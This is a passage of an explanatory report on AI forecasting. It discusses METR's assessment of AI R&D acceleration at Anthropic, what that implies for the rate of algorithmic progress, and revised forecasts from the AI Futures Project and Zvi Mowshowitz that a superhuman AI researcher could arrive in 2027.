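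A forecast based on hardware growth would have missed this. Suppose the index follows the logarithm of effective compute, training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, and algorithms had been improving three-fold a year. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, algorithms would now have to improve about 31-fold a year. The finding is also a problem for the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, which excluded this kind of acceleration. Compute may still matter, however. METR ruled out a change in the growth of training compute, but AI assistants also run on chips, and a company can move chips to them from other work.

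The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. At 1.4, the calculation above gives algorithmic progress of 8.5-fold a year instead of 31-fold. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

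The AI Futures Project responded five days later with an update, predicting in its title that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". Its forecasters now thought that a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research entirely, would probably arrive that year if nobody deliberately slowed down. Lifland's median had been around 2030. The forecasters named METR's report as the largest single reason for the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought that anyone who had believed Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements about their own progress should have changed their forecast months earlier.

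Unused hardware causes less forecasting error when progress is faster. If effective compute is growing at 1.9 times its old logarithmic rate, a tenfold reserve of unused hardware equals less than six months of growth at the trend rate, and doubling MFU equals less than two months.
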